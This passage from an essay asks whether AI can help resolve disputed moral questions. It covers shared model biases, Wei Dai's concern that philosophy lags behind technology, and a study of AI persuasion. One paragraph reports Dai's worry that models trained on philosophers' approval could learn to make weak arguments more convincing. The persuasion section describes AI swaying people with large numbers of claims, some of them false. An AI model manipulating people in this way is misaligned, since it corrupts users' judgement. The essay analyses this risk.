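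Nobody can calculate *r* for disputed moral questions, because that requires knowing which verdicts are wrong. If two models both output that the surgeon acted wrongly, they may both be right, or they may share a bias. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes, but philosophers have such examples only for questions they no longer dispute.

### How extra labour could help

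Some moral questions depend on work that AI can speed up. Bentham's Bulldog cites average utilitarianism as a theory that philosophers now know to be wrong. On this theory, an outcome is better when people's average welfare is higher. Suppose ten people live in agony, with a welfare of −100 each, and someone creates ten more people with a welfare of −90. The average rises to −95, so the theory implies that creating ten miserable people is an improvement. Like the trolley case, this counterexample is quick to check, and AI could look for equally simple objections to thousands of other theories.

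AI could also develop options that few people have had time to explore. Suppose a model wrote 1,000 versions of the principle against using people as a means and tested each against 200 cases. At a minute per test, a person would need more than 3,000 hours, or well over a year of full-time work. The model could pass on only the few versions that fit every case, so philosophers would have less to read. Other models could repeat the exercise for philosophers who judge the cases differently. Each philosopher would then know which principles they could consistently hold, though not whose judgements were right.

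Proofs can reveal inconsistencies in moral theories that can be hard to spot. In 2000 the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no theory for comparing populations of different sizes can meet all of a short list of plausible conditions. The result matters for what people today owe to those who will live in 2500, because present choices affect how many there will be. A model could search for more theorems of this kind, and Lean could check the proofs. Philosophers accept Arrhenius's proof but still disagree about which condition to give up.

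Bentham's Bulldog also argues that advanced AI systems could design better philosophical methods, including ones nobody has thought of yet. They concede that designing such a method might already require the ability to answer unverifiable questions. They also suggest that AI systems may lack common human biases, such as neglecting the scale of a problem because people can't picture it. Spiro's results are a reason for caution, because those models seem to have learned their biases from people.

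An optimist can also reply to the correlation formula that if people know some things they can't check, such as that pointless agony is bad, then shared judgements are not always shared errors. But on disputed questions, the optimist needs a reason beyond the models' agreement to think that they share insight rather than error.

### Wei Dai's worry

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about the methods of philosophy, worries that AI will speed up technology much more than philosophy. *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* compares philosophy to the hands in AI-generated pictures. Image models at the time drew beautiful landscapes but gave people six fingers, likely in part because the training data contained few clear pictures of hands. Good philosophy is also scarce in training data, and Dai adds that people can't quickly produce more of it, don't understand its principles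 well and can't easily tell whether a model is improving at it.

AI-generated hands had already become much better by the time Dai commented on the subject again. Anyone can see when a hand has six fingers, so developers could tell which changes helped. This improvement supports Dai's distinction between the two problems and fits the idea that easy checking drives progress.

One commenter asked why models would not learn to do philosophy well from the existing literature and human feedback. The commenter also thought that people would notice if AI was bad at philosophy and would not trust it with important decisions, just as they would not employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. Dai replied that technology might advance too fast for people to handle it wisely. For example, people might use new technology to lock in their present values permanently, perhaps to show loyalty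 to a religion or ideology. People can probably recover from a bad economic policy, but not from permanently locking in their values.

Another commenter thought that people don't need to solve philosophy first, because AI can help them with it later if they keep control of their future. Dai's worry therefore depends on whether people will have to make irreversible moral decisions before philosophers have caught up. For example, a society that decided in 2040 which values its machines should enforce forever could not act on an argument that appeared in 2060.

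Dai still held this concern in November 2025, when *Problems I've tried to legibilize* listed the need for philosophically competent AI to avoid catastrophic mistakes. In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, Dai and the interviewer Fin Moorhouse discuss how status games distort conversations about morally important decisions. If people hold a moral view partly because their friends admire it, a better argument against it may not change their minds.

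Dai also fears that developers will optimise AI systems for persuasion, and that people will have no defence against bad but convincing philosophical arguments. Training models to do philosophy could accidentally make them better at this kind of persuasion, because a model that learns from philosophers' approval can get it by making weak arguments more convincing.

### Changing minds

AI is already very good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main design, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

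The human persuaders included winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's agreement by 8.3 points, and AI shifted it 4.6 points more. Eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, made no clear difference to the debaters' results.

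In another experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more, and those who had talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more.

AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from how much information it provides. The models made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When limited to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, AI made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of its claims were false.

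Persuasion of this kind does not settle a question, since few people can weigh 37 claims in 14 minutes. Five to ten months later, the effects had also faded, for AI from 12.9 points to 1.9 and for human persuaders from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect.

The experiments concerned policies rather than moral theories, and the participants were members of the public, not philosophers. A model's main advantage might matter less in a debate about the surgeon, which involves few factual claims. But people judge many moral questions partly on facts. Someone deciding whether eating meat is wrong may hear dozens of claims about animals' pain, human health and farming, and may not notice which are false.

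AI labour could thus lead people to agree without having assessed the arguments, a possibility the original argument leaves out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies could decide which positions their models will argue for. If most people discussed a moral question with the same few models, those decisions could make public opinion converge on one answer, which might look like moral progress.

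### When the conclusion follows

More AI labour would add arguments without settling moral questions if only people can assess those arguments, the time they have to do so does not grow, and AI gives them more to read on each question. The same would happen if philosophers still disagreed after assessing every argument, because extra labour would then have no backlog to clear. The surgeon case seems to be a disagreement of this second kind.

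More AI labour can do more than add arguments when a moral question depends on logic, an overlooked case or a fact that people can investigate. AI could help to settle whether a principle is consistent, or whether a policy would harm the people it is meant to protect. More AI labour can also help if AI can sort arguments reliably enough to reduce what people must read, for instance by removing duplicates and invalid arguments.

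Whether more AI labour could settle disputed moral premises depends on whether AI assessors could earn the trust that mathematicians place in one another. The assessors would need some insight into ethics, errors that mostly differ, and a record that gave people reason to believe they had both. Without insight, even independent assessors would only average out their guesses. If they shared a bias, adding more assessors would not remove it. Mathematicians built their record of reliability on proofs that anyone with enough training could check. None of the proposals for new verifiers readily supplies an equivalent for moral premises.
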